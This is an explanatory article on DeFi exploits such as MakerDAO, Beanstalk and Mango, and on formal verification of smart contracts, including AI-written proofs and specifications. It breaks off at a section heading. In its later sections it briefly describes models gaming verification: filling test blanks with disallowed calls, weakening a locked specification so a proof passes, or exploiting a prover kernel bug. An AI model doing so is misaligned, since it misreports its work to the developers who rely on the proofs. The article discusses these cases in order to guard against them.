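On 12 March 2020, as markets fell over the pandemic, ether lost more than 40% of its price in a day, and thousands of loans suddenly had too little collateral. Heavy use of Ethereum drove up transaction fees, and many keepers' programs offered fees too low for the network to process their bids. Other keepers ran out of Dai. A few bidders noticed that they had no competition and won more than a third of the auctions by offering nothing or almost nothing. Borrowers who had expected to lose a penalty of 13% lost all their collateral, and MakerDAO had to sell about $5.3 million worth of new governance tokens to cover the remaining debt.

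This is much like the second-price auction in which Ben bids zero and Ann gets the item for nothing, except that the keepers hadn't colluded and just couldn't get their bids in. MakerDAO's developers had formally verified the core contracts before launch, and the proofs were correct. The auction gave the collateral to the highest bidder, as its specification required, but nothing in the specification required that bid to be anywhere near what the collateral was worth.

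A checker could have written the missing requirement with its premises: collateral sells for at least, say, 90% of its market price, provided that at least two keepers have enough Dai and can get a bid onto the network within ten minutes. Someone then has to ask whether those premises would hold in a crash. In March 2020 the keepers' failures weren't independent, because the same event weakened the loans, raised the fees and used up the keepers' Dai. If ten keepers each failed 10% of the time and did so independently, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion auctions. A model that draws the ether price and the network fee from separate distributions also assumes independence, and will miss crashes in which fees rise as the price falls.

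MakerDAO lengthened the bidding period to six hours and later changed to auctions in which the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Setting a minimum price might be simpler, but if nobody would pay it, the collateral would stay unsold while its value could keep falling.

### When votes can be borrowed

Beanstalk, which issued its own dollar token, gave votes to people who deposited assets with it. A proposal could take effect after one day if two-thirds of the votes supported it, and it could include code that moved the deposits. In April 2022 an attacker used about $1 billion in flash loans to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes for one transaction, approved their own proposal and took all the deposits.

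Beanstalk's voting rule counted votes correctly, but it failed because it gave someone who had deposited a second earlier the same power as someone who had deposited months earlier. Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, said that after the audit the project added the kind of deposit used in the takeover. If so, the voting rule may have been reasonably safe until people could turn borrowed money into votes, and a reviewer who looked only at the new deposit code might have found nothing wrong.

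Checking that nobody can vote with a deposit made after the proposal was published would have exposed the flaw. Many governance systems enforce this by basing votes on a record of everyone's holdings at an earlier date. An attacker then has to hold the assets for days, so a flash loan doesn't work. But a rich enough attacker can still buy the votes, so the checker also needs to compare the cost of buying a majority with what a majority can take, which at Beanstalk was everything.

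The attacker's proposal to Beanstalk was public for the required one-day delay before the vote that carried it out, but nobody stopped it. A delay protects users only if somebody reads the proposal and works out what it does. A vote may therefore give less protection when an AI system has written a long proposal.

### When the attacker uses their own money

Mango Markets let people borrow against their trading positions. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself in contracts tied to Mango's own token, MNGO, and bought MNGO on the outside exchanges that Mango used to price it. The token was thinly traded, and its price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. This raised the paper value of Eisenberg's position enough for him to borrow about $110 million of other users' assets against it, as DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* recounts.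 He later returned $67 million after a vote by the project's token holders.

Mango's price oracle correctly reported the prices people were paying on those exchanges. Eisenberg used several million dollars of his own instead of a flash loan, so a rule against moving a price and using it in the same transaction wouldn't have stopped him. The comparison that bZx needed would have worked here too, as long as the checker included the outside markets. So little MNGO was traded that a few million dollars could move its price a long way, yet Mango let users borrow many times that amount against it. A cap on borrowing against MNGO, based on how much of the token the market could absorb, would have limited the loss.

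To catch economic failures, a checker therefore needs a model of the contract's surroundings that covers how much it costs to move each price, what people can borrow, how the network behaves when it is busy, and what each participant would gain by doing something the designer didn't anticipate. Such a model can be wrong in ways that a statement about balances cannot. For example, a proof that Mango was safe at one level of trading in MNGO would have stopped applying as soon as trading fell.

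### Was the Mango trade a crime?

Eisenberg called it a "successful and legal trading strategy". The argument behind this, often called "code is law", is that people may do anything on a blockchain that the code allows. But in 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud.

In May 2025 the judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors hadn't shown that Eisenberg told Mango anything false. Mango had no terms of service and, on the judge's reading, no rule that users must repay what they took through its "borrow" function. Mango's software had also measured the collateral's market value itself. Subramanian set aside the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try those charges, which left open whether the trades were unlawful manipulation.

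The ruling gives only limited support to the idea that "code is law". WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court considered Mango's design only when assessing conduct on Mango itself. The court judged the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market.

Prosecutors have appealed against the acquittal. In a December 2025 brief, they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they repaid. They also said that Mango's algorithm was no different in kind from the software banks use to approve loans. If the appeal succeeds, a project's written explanations could count against someone who exploits its code. For now, designers who rely on unwritten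 assumptions about what users won't do have weak legal and technical protection.

Blockchain communities have also been inconsistent about treating code as law. In July 2016 most of Ethereum's users adopted a change to the network that returned The DAO's ether to its investors, while a minority refused and kept the original blockchain running as Ethereum Classic. DL News reports that Gnosis Chain, a smaller network, made a similar change to recover $9 million lost in the Balancer hack. But Ethereum's users never agreed to release the money frozen in the Parity wallets, so a designer can't know in advance which losses a community will reverse.

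### How much money is lost this way?

Attacks on infrastructure and operations, rather than flaws in contracts, caused most of the losses from crypto hacks in the first half of 2026. These attacks were chiefly thefts of private keys (the secret codes that authorise transactions). TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts 207 hacks in that period, a record, with losses of $972 million. Contract exploits accounted for 125 of the hacks. Attacks on infrastructure and operations accounted for about 15% of the hacks and 76% of the losses.

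That leaves at most about $233 million for everything else, including $24 million that criminals took by physically threatening somebody. So the 125 contract exploits cost at most about $210 million, or an average of $1.7 million each. The median loss across hacks of all kinds was much smaller, at $219,000. TRM Labs also says that contract exploits increasingly combine several manipulations instead of relying on one coding flaw, which is another reason to test sequences of operations.

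Other firms' totals are similar. Immunefi's figures, reported in The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026), match TRM Labs' exactly, so they may well come from the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The security company Blockaid attributes about $789 million, or 74% of the stolen funds, to compromised keys and other operational failures, according to Unchained (2026). Counts of incidents vary much more. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites a Quill Audits report that found $935.3 million lost in just 87 DeFi hacks. The firms evidently differ about which small thefts to include, which hardly affects the total.

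The change in infrastructure's share of losses between 2025 and 2026 is not reliable evidence of a trend. FXStreet's *DeFi hack losses drop 80% from 2022 peak as security defenses improve* (2026) reports Immunefi's finding that flaws in the logic of DeFi services account for 89.1% of DeFi losses, and ChainCatcher puts the share from stolen keys and other infrastructure failures at 10.3% in 2025. These percentages cover only DeFi, so they leave out that year's largest theft, $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The 2026 percentages cover all crypto hacks, and two thefts dominate them. In April, attackers linked to North Korea compromised infrastructure to take about $285 million from the DeFi service Drift and $292 million from another, KelpDAO. Without those two thefts, infrastructure's share of losses in the first half of 2026 falls from 76% to about 41%.

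Nearly all of the fall in DeFi losses between 2022 and 2025 came from bridges (services that move assets between blockchains), which weakens the claim that DeFi as a whole has become much safer. Immunefi, which sells bug bounties and audit competitions, reports that total losses fell by 74%, from $2.62 billion to $680.3 million, and partly credits those services. By its own figures, bridges accounted for 73% of the losses in 2022 and 3% in 2025. That implies that losses outside bridges fell by only 7%, from about $707 million to about $660 million. Monthly totals are also weak evidence of a trend. The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026) gives a figure below the monthly average for the first half of the year, but a single large theft would have put it above.

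Checking the code can establish what a thief could do with a stolen key, though it can't prevent the theft. For each key with special powers, a checker can ask how much its holder could take and how quickly, and can turn the answer into an ordinary property of the code, such as "no single key can move more than 2% of deposits in a day". Trail of Bits recommends such limits, along with timelocks and a separate power to pause the contract. These controls also reduce the damage from undiscovered flaws. Because timelocks also delay repairs, as at Moonwell, some projects have one key that can pause the contract immediately but do nothing else.

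## What does a formal proof about a contract establish?

A formal proof establishes that a mathematical description of a contract has a stated property in every case the description covers, whereas a test checks only the inputs that somebody tried.

To prove that a contract has some property, someone first states the property in a precise language. A tool then translates the contract into mathematics and combines it with the property to produce logical conditions. In most tools, a program called a solver searches for a case that breaks the property. In others, a person supplies an argument that no such case exists, and a proof checker confirms each step.

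### One invariant, with numbers

Suppose an automated market maker holds 1,000 units each of two tokens, X and Y, and charges no fee. Its developers want this invariant:

reserve of X × reserve of Y ≥ 1,000,000

If the product falls, a trader has taken out more than they paid for, at the expense of the people who deposited the tokens.

A trader adds 10 X. To keep the product at 1,000,000, the pool should be left with about 990.10 Y, so it owes the trader 9.90. The contract can only pay whole units and has to round:

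- Rounded down to 9, the product becomes 1,010 × 991 = 1,000,910.
- Rounded up to 10, the product becomes 1,010 × 990 = 999,900, and the invariant fails.

One unit of a real token is usually worth far less than a cent, but Balancer's loss came from an error of this kind.

A tester who tried a trade of 10 X would catch the mistake if they remembered to compare the products. A prover doesn't need anyone to pick the 10. It treats the reserves x and y, the amount added a and the payout b as unknowns, and asks the solver whether any whole numbers satisfy all of these conditions at once:

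x · y ≥ 1,000,000
a ≥ 1
b = a · y / (x + a), rounded up
(x + a) · (y − b) < 1,000,000

The first three lines describe an acceptable pool, a trade and the code's response. The last line negates the invariant, so any solution is a bug.

Tools for this job are called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. Certora (2022) illustrates them with two formulas. The formula x·x > 4 is satisfiable, and a solver might return x = 3. The formula x·x + 1 < 0 has no solution, which a solver can prove without trying every number. For the pool that rounds up, the solver finds a solution, which the prover reports as a counterexample: reserves of 1,000 each, a trade of 10 X, a payout of 10 Y, and a final product of 999,900.

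The solver could also return a trade of 1 X, where the trader is owed 0.999 but gets 1. That leaves a product of 999,999. A solver returns the first solution it finds, so a harmless-looking counterexample doesn't show that the worst case is harmless.

If the developers change the code to round down, no solution exists. The proof takes three lines:

b ≤ a · y / (x + a)
so y − b ≥ x · y / (x + a)
so (x + a) · (y − b) ≥ x · y

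The proof doesn't use the specific numbers 1,000 and 10, so it covers every trade in every pool with positive reserves. A prover working on the real code must also check that a · y either stays within Ethereum's limit for whole numbers, 2²⁵⁶ − 1, or causes the code to revert.

### Following every path through the code

A real swap function also checks balances, updates records and calls the token contracts. One way to cover all of this is symbolic execution, in which a tool runs the code with unknowns in place of numbers. When the code reaches an "if" that depends on an unknown, the tool follows both branches and saves the condition for each. At the end of each path, the solver checks whether any input meets all the conditions on that path and also breaks the property.

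The ethereum.org guide *Formal verification of smart contracts* describes a function that fails only when its input is above 5 and below 10. Random inputs from Ethereum's full range of numbers would almost never trigger the failure. Symbolic execution collects the two conditions, and a solver finds a number that meets both, such as 7.

The mathematical description has to match what the network runs. Developers usually write contracts in a language called Solidity, and a compiler turns this into bytecode, the instructions that the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) carries out. Some tools analyse the Solidity code, which is easier to follow, but the proof then depends on the compiler being correct. In 2023, a bug in the compiler for Vyper, another contract language, broke the protection against reentrancy in correctly written contracts and led to thefts of tens of millions of dollars (Card and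 Marmsoler, in *7th International Workshop on Formal Methods for Blockchains*, edited by Bartoletti and Marmsoler, 2026).

Other tools analyse the bytecode, so they need a description of the EVM. KEVM is a complete one, and Park, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built a prover from it in *A Formal Verification Tool for Ethereum VM Bytecode*. Card and Marmsoler wrote another that covers every current instruction and checked it by running 25,000 cases from Ethereum's official test suite. Even a bytecode proof therefore depends partly on ordinary testing to show that the description behaves like the real machine.

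Ten if statements in a row can produce 1,024 paths, and a loop with no fixed limit produces infinitely many. Certora's tool combines many paths into one formula so that the solver doesn't have to check them one at a time, but loops remain a problem.

### From one transaction to all of them

Users may call a contract millions of times, in any order, so provers use induction to show that an invariant holds throughout. Certora's *Inductive Properties* describes two steps. The tool first runs the code that sets up the contract and checks that the invariant holds. It then assumes that the invariant holds in an arbitrary state, runs any one function with any inputs, and checks that the invariant still holds. If both checks succeed, the invariant holds after any number of calls.

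The pool that rounds down passes, because its product starts at 1,000,000 and no trade can lower it. Suppose the developers then add a function for withdrawing deposits, and the owner of a tenth of the pool withdraws 100 of each token. The product falls to 900 × 900 = 810,000, and the prover reports a violation although nobody has lost anything. The developers have to restate the property, for example as a requirement that the product divided by the square of the number of shares never falls. That figure is 1 both before the withdrawal, when there are 1,000 shares, and after it, when there are 900.

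The second step covers every function, so with the collateral rule from the previous section it would have flagged Euler's donation function. *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols*, by Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues, lists among Certora's successes a proof that accounts in Euler's rebuilt version stay healthy.

Induction can also produce a false alarm. Suppose developers try to prove that the pool never runs out of Y. The prover may start from a state with 0 X and 5 Y, where a trader who adds 1 X is owed all 5 Y. The pool can never reach that state, but the proof's only assumption, that Y is above zero, doesn't rule it out. Certora calls this a counterexample to induction. The developers can fix it by proving the stronger claim that both reserves stay above zero, since the proof for each reserve can then assume that the other was above zero before the transaction.

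Finding the stronger statement is often the hard part, and some tools search for it automatically. One is the SMTChecker, which has come with the Solidity compiler since 2019. It treats a "require" condition as an assumption and an "assert" condition as something to prove. *SolCMC*, by Alt, Blicha and colleagues, describes using it on a 1,200-line implementation of a type of token that notifies the recipient of each transfer, to check whether a transfer can change the total number of tokens. In just under three minutes, the tool found that it can, because the recipient's contract can respond to the notification by destroying some of its tokens before the transfer ends.

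The tool checked such a recipient without being told to, because it models any unknown contract as one that may call back any number of times. The DAO needed this check. Alt and colleagues then added a lock that blocks calls back into the token during a transfer, and the tool proved the property in 26 seconds.

### Where solvers get stuck

No program can settle every property of every other program, so a solver may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. A timeout gives no information about whether the contract is safe. Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification* warns that the tool may leave several properties of a large contract unsettled and tells users to regard each one it proves as "an important achievement".

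Market makers are especially hard to verify because solvers handle multiplication of unknowns poorly. Sagiv and colleagues describe Certora's work on Uniswap, a large trading service whose code converts between prices and numbered price steps. The solver timed out on one property, so the team replaced the conversion functions with a few facts about them, such as that a higher step always has a higher price. This cut the number of hard operations from about 90 to 3, and the solver finished in 36 minutes.

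Certora calls such a replacement a summary. It is safe if the real function has all the listed properties, which somebody has to check separately. According to Certora's 2022 paper, users can skip that check for convenience, but the result then depends on an unproved assumption. If a summary leaves out too much, the solver may report a counterexample that the real code can't produce, and a person has to work out why.

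| Tool | What it analyses | What it automates | Where it needs bounds or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMTChecker | Solidity code | Searches for violations, and for invariants that rule them out | People may have to simplify code that it can't settle |
| Halmos and hevm | Bytecode | Follow paths with unknown inputs | Loops need a limit |
| Certora Prover | Bytecode | Checks rules against every function | People write the rules and summaries, and loops have a limit by default |
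| KEVM and Kontrol, a tool built on it | Bytecode | Follow paths using a full description of the EVM | People supply facts about loops and step in when the prover is stuck |
| Lean, Rocq and Isabelle | Anything that a person defines in them | Check every step of a proof | People supply much of the proof |

The tools in the last row are interactive provers. A person states a theorem and builds the proof, with automatic help on routine steps, and a small core program checks each step against the rules of logic. This takes longer than using a solver, but it can prove results that solvers can't.

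*Formalizing Automated Market Makers in the Lean 4 Theorem Prover* (Pusceddu and Bartoletti, 2024) proves facts about market makers that researchers had proved only on paper. In the 2026 workshop proceedings, Dessalvi, Bartoletti and Lluch-Lafuente extended this work to pools that charge fees, in about 3,500 lines of Lean. They proved, for example, that a trader does better with one large trade than with the same trade split in two. In one example, a trader who swaps 100 tokens at once receives 119.712 of the other token, and one who swaps 40 and then 60 receives 119.696.

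These proofs treat reserves as real numbers, which is reasonable for studying trading strategies but leaves out rounding. The pool that rounds up and the pool that rounds down therefore have the same model, so no theorem about that model could expose the bug in the example. *Foundational Verification of Smart Contracts through Verified Compilation* (2024) gets closer to running code. It describes a market maker, modelled on an earlier version of Uniswap and proved correct in an interactive prover, and a compiler with its own proof.

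### What a "pass" can mean

Checking tools can report success in three situations that give very different amounts of assurance. For the pool that rounds down, they would look like this:

| Result | What somebody checked | What could still break the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| No bug found | 10,000 sample trades | Any trade outside the sample |
| Proved up to a bound | Every sequence of up to four trades, in pools below a certain size | A fifth trade, or a larger pool |
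| Proved for all inputs | Any trade from any state in which the invariant holds | Only something outside the mathematical description or its assumptions |

If one trade in a million triggers a flaw, 10,000 random trades will miss it 99% of the time. Fuzzers choose inputs more cleverly, but a clean run still shows only that none of the inputs tried exposed a bug.

Bounded results are easier to misread, because a tool's headline result can look like a full proof. *Formally Verifying Loops* (Schaffranek, 2024) tries to prove that a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop always returns n(n + 1)/2. By default, Halmos follows a loop at most twice, which covers only n = 0, 1 and 2. It printed "PASS", with a warning that it hadn't explored every path. Raising the limit to 256 still covered only 257 of the 2¹²⁸ values the proof was meant to cover. With similar limits, hevm printed "QED"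 and Kontrol printed "PROOF PASSED", again with warnings.

By default, the Certora Prover reports a failure if a loop might run longer than its limit, but users can switch to an optimistic mode that ignores longer runs. Certora's *Loop Unrolling* shows how this mode can mislead, using a function that counts up to n and returns n. In optimistic mode with a limit of two, the tool accepts the false rule that the function always returns less than 5. The documentation of another checker, ESBMC, uses the more careful phrase "no bug up to bound N".

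Bounded proofs can still be very useful. If a function loops once for each token in a pool, a proof limited to two iterations leaves out pools with three or more tokens but covers every possible amount in smaller pools. *Formal State-Machine Models for Uniswap v3 Concentrated-Liquidity AMMs* (2025) reports an exhaustive check of a small pool with whole-number reserves. Within the check's limits, no sequence of up to four trades lets a trader restore the pool's original reserves and profit from rounding alone. This is good evidence about short sequences, but the check could miss a flaw like Balancer's, which mattered only once the pool was in an unusual state.

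To remove the limit, somebody has to supply a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop. For the adding function, the fact is that the running total equals i(i + 1)/2 after i passes. Schaffranek had to read the compiled bytecode to state this in a form that Kontrol accepts. Kontrol checked the fact, then proved the formula for every n below 2¹²⁸ in 48 seconds. Schaffranek chose that ceiling to keep the sum from getting too large for Ethereum's numbers, so "all inputs" here means all inputs that meet a stated assumption.

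Exclusions can weaken a full proof in a similar way. Certora's *Invariants* warns that if users filter out some of a contract's functions, the tool can mark an invariant as verified even though the contract can violate it. A check of Euler that filtered out the donation function could have reported success. Anyone relying on a proof should ask for its settings, assumptions and exclusions as well as the result.

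### What it took to verify one contract

To help run Ethereum, people lock up ether through one deposit contract, which held over 9.1 million ether by early 2022. It has only about 100 lines of code, but they are hard to follow. The contract condenses the list of all deposits into one short fingerprint, calculated from a tree with room for about 4.3 billion entries. Recalculating the whole tree for every deposit would take far too much computation, so the contract stores a few dozen intermediate values and uses them to update the fingerprint.

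In *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract*, Park, Zhang and Rosu proved that this shortcut gives the same fingerprint as the full calculation. They then used KEVM to prove that the compiled bytecode, about 3,000 instructions long, carries out the shortcut correctly. The work took seven person-weeks, not counting discussions with the developers. The engineers had doctorates in formal methods and more than two years' experience with smart contracts. Their specification of the bytecode was about 1,000 lines long, or ten lines for every line of the contract. About a fifth of the time spent on the bytecode went to redoing proofs after bug fixes changed the bytecode.

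Park and colleagues had read the code and believed it was correct, but they found a bug when they failed to prove it. When the tree was completely full, the contract returned the fingerprint of an empty one. Nobody could have triggered this bug in practice, since it needed over 4 billion deposits of at least 1 ether each and fewer than 130 million ether existed. A more serious bug made the contract accept certain badly formatted deposits, and anyone who sent one by mistake would have lost their money.

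These results apply to a version of the contract written in Vyper. The developers later rewrote it in Solidity, and the firm Runtime Verification, where Park and colleagues worked, verified the new bytecode in June 2020, according to eth2book's *Part 2*.

Some of the argument about the shortcut existed only on paper, so Cassez (2021), in *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny*, wrote a version that a computer checks in full. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover. The work took 12 person-weeks and about 3,500 lines, almost 90% of which were proofs and supporting definitions. The proof covers the algorithm but not the bytecode. Cassez also confirmed that a line the developers had added "just to be safe" can never run.

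Alt and colleagues later used the SMTChecker to prove that last fact automatically in 22 seconds. But they first had to rewrite the code's test for odd numbers in an equivalent form that suited the solver, and even then a second solver had not proved it after an hour. So automation can quickly prove one narrow property of a contract, but proving the whole calculation correct took experts weeks.

Most projects don't pay for that much work. Least Authority, an audit firm, writes in *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) that guarantees that extend to the deployed code are rarely feasible in an audit of a few weeks, partly because young projects change their code so often. The firm uses formal tools mainly to find suspicious cases for its auditors to investigate.

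Even the deposit contract's specification at first failed to account for changes in Ethereum's fees for computation. Park and colleagues had required the contract to work under the current fees, but network upgrades sometimes change them. The Vyper compiler had fixed in advance how much the contract would pay for one basic operation. If an upgrade had raised the fee above that amount, the contract would have rejected every later deposit, however much the user offered to pay. The engineers discovered this late in the project, when the developers went through the specification with them.

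## Can AI write the specification and the proof as well as the code?

AI systems can now write all three. People can most safely leave the proof to an author they don't trust, because a small program can check it regardless of who wrote it, whereas no program can check that a specification describes the right behavior.

### Why nobody has to trust the author of a proof

A formal proof can be checked without trusting whoever or whatever wrote it. Factoring is similar: finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm 83 and 97 by multiplying them, even if they came from a lucky guess. If a model writes an invalid step in a Lean or Rocq proof, the kernel (the prover's small core program) rejects the proof. The model can retry any number of times, and its failed attempts don't make the proof that finally passes less reliable.

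But if the person who wanted the factors had actually needed those of 8,053, multiplying 83 by 97 wouldn't reveal the mistake. The same goes for a theorem about a contract. For the market maker in the previous section, where a trader adds a units of X and receives b units of Y, the kernel could confirm either of these:

(x + a) · (y − b) ≥ x · y
(x + a) · (y − b) ≥ 0

The first specification holds only if the pool rounds payouts down, while the second also holds for the faulty pool that rounds up and pays traders too much. Both can have valid proofs, and only a reader who knows what the pool is for can tell that the second is useless.

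*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) explains that the proofs need no outside review, but the definitions, the description of the machine and the prover itself do. A mistake in any of them can undo the result, because a proof has to hold for every case. A bug report needs to show only one case, which a reader can usually reproduce.

The asymmetry hardly matters when the statement is short and everybody agrees on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but nobody has to read them to believe the result, because the theorem takes one line to state and a separate tool called a comparator confirmed that Claude had proved the version in Lean's standard library. A new lending contract, however, has no agreed statement for a comparator to check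 a proof against.

Reviewers still have to check that a Lean proof has no unfinished steps, which Lean lets an author mark with the word "sorry", and that it doesn't include the conclusion as an assumption. Keles also notes that people now discuss whether a model could have got a false proof accepted by exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code prevents the agents that write proofs from making their job easier by changing what they have to prove. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used it to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The prover agents wrote about 6.5 million lines, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. That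 is 0.4% as much text, but it's still a lot to review line by line.

### Drafting properties from old ones

Verification needs a specification, and few people know how to write one. *PropertyGPT* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) has a model adapt properties that experts wrote for other contracts. It draws on 623 properties from 23 projects that had used Certora's prover, each indexed by the code it describes. Given a new function, the tool looks for similar code, typically retrieves 10 to 20 properties, and has GPT-4 rewrite each one to fit. If a draft doesn't compile, GPT-4 tries to fix it using the compiler's error messages. The tool then ranks the drafts and passes the best ones to a prover, which checks the new function against them.

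Properties that experts wrote for sound functions describe what functions of that kind should do, so adapting them makes the drafts less dependent on the code under review. A model that sees only a faulty function may write a property that describes what the function does, including the fault. Euler's other functions all checked that a borrower's debt was still covered, so a property adapted from one of them could have exposed the missing check in the donation function.

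In one test, Liu and colleagues held back 90 of the human-written properties, and experts judged that PropertyGPT had produced equivalents for 80% of them. About a third of its drafts matched nothing the humans had written (its precision was 64%). Liu and colleagues say these extra drafts were generally also true of the code, but a true property can still be useless, like the second theorem about the pool.

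The tool also detected 9 of 13 known flaws from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities and 17 of 24 past attacks. GPT-4 may have read about some of these during training, so previously unknown bugs are better evidence. In four projects that offered bounties, the tool reported 22 problems, and the projects confirmed and fixed 12. Those 12 earned $8,256, an average of $688 each. Euler had been offering $1 million for a serious bug, so most of the 12 were probably minor.

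This method depends on precedent. A rule against voting with newly made deposits would have saved Beanstalk, but a tool can borrow that rule only if an earlier project wrote it down.

### Claims of a flaw that anyone can run

A model can also try to show that a property is false. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) accepts such a claim only with a witness, a concrete case that anyone can run to see the property fail.

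The user writes the property as a test with blanks. A blank can stand for an amount, an account, a series of transactions or a whole contract, and the test passes only if what fills the blanks breaks the property. GPT-5 proposes how to fill them. A person then checks that each blank holds the right kind of thing, since a model could otherwise cheat, for example by putting an extra call where a number belongs. The tool then runs the completed test. If the test fails, GPT-5 gets the reason and can try again, up to three rounds.

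One of the properties is that when one user withdraws money from a simple bank contract, nobody else's balance changes. This is false, even though the withdrawal code updates only the withdrawer's record. The withdrawer may itself be a contract that responds to the payment by passing the money to a second contract, which deposits it back in the bank. The second contract's balance then changes during the first contract's withdrawal, although nobody loses anything. Certora's prover had wrongly reported the property as true. The SMTChecker gave no answer with one solver, and with another it returned "false" without a counterexample.

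Bartoletti and Lipparini ran 110 tasks, each pairing a property with one version of this bank contract. The property held in 57 of them, and Neuroforger raised no false alarms. The tool produced witnesses for 48 of the other 53. The researchers excluded one of the five misses from the score because a witness would have needed 2²⁵⁶ − 1 calls, and they constructed witnesses for the remaining four by hand. Since every task used a version of the same very small contract, it's unclear how well the method would work on a full lending service.

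When Neuroforger finds no witness, it returns "true?", with a question mark because nothing certifies the answer. Of the 61 scored answers of this kind, 4 were wrong. A user can therefore rely on Neuroforger when it reports that a property fails, but not when it reports that one holds, which a complete proof would certify.

Some failures can't be demonstrated by a single run of the contract. The Parity wallets violated the property that owners can always get their money out, and proving that violation requires showing that no possible action would release the money. Neuroforger's language can't generally express properties of this kind.

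### Writing the contract with a prover in the loop

PropertyGPT and Neuroforger both start from finished code, whereas Certora has been working on using its prover while a model is still writing the contract. *Securing AI-Assisted DeFi Development with Formal Verification* (Sagiv, 2025) presented formal verification as a way to guide models towards more reliable code as well as to check their output. *Harnessing LLMs to generate secure code* (Sagiv and Toman, 2026) describes an open-source platform that begins with an informal specification. A model and the prover then derive a contract that provably meets the formal version of that specification.

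A prover helps a model in this role because it returns a specific counterexample. For the pool that rounds up, a single bad trade is enough to show the model which line to change. A scanner's warning that the arithmetic looks suspicious would help much less.

In Certora's process, people still audit both the formal specification and the code. Turning an informal request into a formal specification involves choices that the prover can't check. For example, "Borrowers must stay solvent" could mean solvent at the price oracle's latest price or at the price the collateral would sell for.

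A team could also have a model attack each contract that the prover passes, then repair whatever the attack exposes and run the prover again. If an attack succeeds against a contract with a valid proof, the proof must have missed something, such as an unstated property or a false assumption. The specification then needs repairing along with the code, or the next version may have the same gap. A failed attack is only weak evidence that there is no gap, and weaker still if the same model wrote the specification and planned the attack, because it may overlook the same possibility both times.

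A loop of this kind can also go wrong if the model is free to edit the specification. When a proof keeps failing, weakening the specification may well be an easier way to make it pass than correcting the code. AlphaProof Code avoids this by locking the specification before the proof agents start. A team writing a contract could do the same, and let the model request changes to the specification but not make them.

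Some researchers have also removed the need to trust the compiler. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) have an agent write Lean proofs that a contract's bytecode matches a high-level specification, whichever language or compiler produced the bytecode. In *evm-smith*, Claude wrote the bytecode directly. One result is an 86-byte contract that exchanges ether for tokens, with a Lean proof of its solvency that contains no "sorry" placeholders for unproved steps. The experiment was meant to test whether a model could prove such a property even when malicious outside contracts call back in, as The DAO's attacker did. If it could, people would need to read only the specification.

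The human work needed for such proofs seems to be falling fast. *Part 1 of an explainer series on formally verifying DeFi in Lean* describes an experiment with simple token and vault contracts in which a model recently completed proofs that had needed manual work six months earlier. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives a rough estimate of the time saved. In July 2025 the company's engineers spent four person-weeks proving that any transaction its blockchain accepts can pay its fees. They wouldn't be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of that work, which would cut the time to under a week, but they haven't tested this by repeating the proof.

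### 180 million lines of proof

The contracts in these experiments are small, so the best evidence that AI-written proofs can cover large amounts of code comes from ordinary software. Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

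The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source software. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes inputs to a library and reports any crash. The researchers turned these tests into theorems, each stating that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved this for 239 tests in a few weeks. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

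*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. By comparison, the experts who verified Ethereum's deposit contract spent seven person-weeks on about 3,000 instructions, though they proved a much more demanding property.

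The guarantees have several limits:

- They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor far less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof for an x86 program and says that x86 is notably harder to model.
- Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and the proof relies on a description of how Linux behaves.
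- Inputs of 64 MB or more are excluded, and so is any part of a library that the chosen tests don't reach.
- A program can pass and still give wrong answers, as long as it doesn't crash.

Anthropic also published specifications for targets that Claude couldn't prove. The figure of 239 therefore counts successes and isn't a success rate.

### What carries over to contracts

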